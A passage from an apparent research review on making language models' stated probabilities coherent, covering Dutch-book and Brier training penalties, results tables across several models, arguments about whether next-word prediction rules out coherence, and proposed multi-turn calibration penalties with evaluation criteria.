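| None | | 0.237 | 0.097 | 55.3% | 73.0% |
| Facts only | 10 | 0.282 | 0.116 | 83.2% | 94.0% |
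| Facts, Dutch-book penalty | 4 | 0.003 | 0.043 | 78.9% | 70.4% |
| Facts, Brier penalty | 10 | 0.118 | 0.137 | | |
| Facts, both penalties | 10 | 0.0015 | 0.041 | 84.8% | 91.4% |

The fourth row supports the Baikal arithmetic. When training also included questions about negations, the Brier penalty alone cut contradictions between claims and their negations by more than half. Only the Dutch-book penalty made answers agree between formats.

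It is less certain that the Brier penalty prevented the collapse, because Dragonevskiy made two other changes. He reduced the weight of the Dutch-book penalty from 1 to 0.3, and he began saving the model every 200 steps and keeping the version with the best mix of accuracy and coherence. The lower weight wasn't the reason, since four further runs at the original weight also did well. But keeping the best saved version could hide a collapse later in training. Even with all these changes, two of the ten runs missed his standard for stability, one of them narrowly.

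The gains carried over to some new material. In Phi-3.5, a model from another family, the loss between formats fell from 0.125 to 0.061, and accuracy on facts was 82.2%, compared with 77.6% after factual training alone. The same model stayed nearly coherent when the questions expressed negation with a phrase it hadn't seen in training, with a loss of 0.005 compared with 0.126 for the control. Dragonevskiy also replaced the fixed formulas with a small network that had to find profitable bets among decoys. The network learned to put 75% of its stakes on real contradictions, and the language model became about as coherent as it had with the formulas.

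The larger Qwen2.5-7B was harder to train. One of its four runs collapsed to 51.3% accuracy on facts. Changing the penalty weights avoided this in four follow-up runs, two for each setting.

A simpler alternative to training is to correct the model's answers afterwards. The operator asks about both a claim and its negation, then shifts the two probabilities by equal amounts until they sum to 1. In the untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B, this raised accuracy on such pairs from 52.7% to 61.2%. Averaging the probabilities for two wordings of the same claim, so that they agree, lowered accuracy from 50.0% to 46.8%. Predd and colleagues' theorem guarantees a better Brier score in both cases, but accuracy depends only on which side of 50% an answer falls, and averaging can move a right answer to the wrong side.

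### Whether next-word prediction rules out coherence

According to two arguments, the trouble lies in predicting text, so more data and larger models won't remove it. Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, considers a model that spreads its probability over several numbers it might write. Suppose it is about to state the chances that a museum opened in 1958, that it opened in 1962, and that it opened in one of those two years. The model could write any of three sets of figures.

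| | 1958 | 1962 | Either year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set (probability 0.4) | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second set (probability 0.3) | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third set (probability 0.3) | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Number the model writes | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | 21% | 25% | 46% |

Each set is coherent. But if the model always writes the most probable number, it takes the first two figures from the first set and the last from the other two sets, which both give 30%. A bettor could sell the model a ticket on each year, each paying 100 dollars if it wins, for 30 and 40 dollars, buy back a 100-dollar ticket on either year for 30, and keep 40 dollars whatever happened. Sampling each number according to its probability would make the contradictions worse.

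The argument assumes that the model's probabilities for different questions fit together in meaning, that they are spread over several numbers, and that each question comes in a separate prompt. Goldstein accepts that the barrier disappears within a single conversation, where a model that has already written 30% and 40% can calculate that the third figure must be 70%.

The assumption about spread is the weakest when it comes to training. Goldstein defends it by pointing out that a model trained to predict varied text has to give some probability to several continuations, and treats later fine-tuning as irrelevant. But a model trained on ConfTuner's loss gets its best score by putting all its probability on one number. If, for every claim, that number is the true chance that the claim is right, the answers are coherent.

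The weighted averages in the last row of the table add up correctly, so a tester with access to log-probabilities can also avoid this kind of incoherence by averaging over the numbers the model might write. Goldstein therefore shows that writing the single most likely number can cause incoherence, which is a narrower claim than his title makes.

Dragonevskiy argues that the wording of a question can change a model's confidence in a claim. If half of the training text came from an author who asserts the claim and half from one who denies it, each with a recognizable style, a model that predicted this text perfectly might give the claim 80% after a question in the first style and 20% after the same question in the second. Both figures are correct predictions of the text that follows. But a bettor could sell the model a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true for 80 cents in the first style,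 and buy the same ticket from it for 20 cents in the second, for a sure gain of 60 cents.

Dragonevskiy accepts that in the training text, style is real evidence about who is writing, so the model is right to use it there. When people use the model, however, the person asking chooses the style, and that choice usually carries no information about the claim. The argument therefore assumes that the two questions are equivalent and that the model has learned only to predict text, so it doesn't show how much of the problem remains after training for truthfulness or calibration.

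A user who writes like someone who believes a claim might raise the model's confidence in it without offering any evidence. A penalty could target this failure by comparing the model's confidence on the same question after messages in different styles.

### Extending the penalty across turns

RLCR, ConfTuner and Dragonevskiy's method all score answers to single questions. MTCal trains on conversations, but it trains a probe and leaves the model unchanged. The fine-tuning that reduced drift used lists of repeated answers rather than exchanges with a user.

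A training penalty for inconsistent confidence across turns would be based on the martingale property. This property is closely related to what philosophers call the Reflection principle, which requires an agent's present probability to match its estimate of its future one. In *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, Zollman and Dorst (2024) examine the objection that the Dutch-book argument for this principle works only if agents are certain of their own probabilities. A developer can partly avoid this difficulty by trying each possible next message in a saved copy of the conversation, so the model never has to predict its own later answers.

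One could then train on three quantities together:

1. the Brier score for the claim at every turn;
2. the Dutch-book loss for the claim, its negation and its rivals, read in separate copies at the same turn;
3. the squared gap between the present probability and the weighted average of the later ones.

The first quantity, the Brier score, can distinguish a model that never updates from one that updates correctly, but the third can't. In the earlier example of the clue, the expected Brier score after the message is 0.24 for the model that never updates and 0.18 for the one that updates correctly. If training covered every claim at every turn with known answers, the Brier score alone would in principle be enough to teach coherence, because the probabilities with the best expected score are also coherent. The two penalties are useful for claims whose answers nobody knows.

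The training conversations would need to include real evidence as well as empty objections. When Ma and colleagues tried to train a model to resist unsupported pressure, it also learned to ignore good corrections, and a penalty on changes of confidence could easily have the same effect. If the conversations used simulated users and the prompt specified how reliable each one was, the developer would know how much each message should change the model's confidence.

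Such a method should have to pass at least these tests:

- **New claims and wordings.** The complement sum and the sum over rivals improve at every turn, by more than the noise floor, on topics and phrasings that training didn't use.
- **Informative confidence.** The Brier score and AUROC at each turn don't get worse, and the model beats a constant answer of 50%.
- **Sound updating.** Confidence stays put after placebo turns and uninformative objections, and moves by about the right amount after evidence, whether the model's first answer was right or wrong.
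- **Fair baselines.** The model does better than one trained with the same labels and a Brier penalty on both claims and negations, and better than an untrained model whose answers the operator corrects afterwards. The developer uses the same rule to choose which saved version of each model to test.
- **Repeated runs.** The developer reports every run, including those that collapse.

The tests also have to measure confidence in the form that users will see. Dragonevskiy trained and tested the probabilities that a model assigns to answers such as "yes" and "true", but a model could make those probabilities coherent while still writing that it is 80% confident in a claim and 70% confident in its negation.
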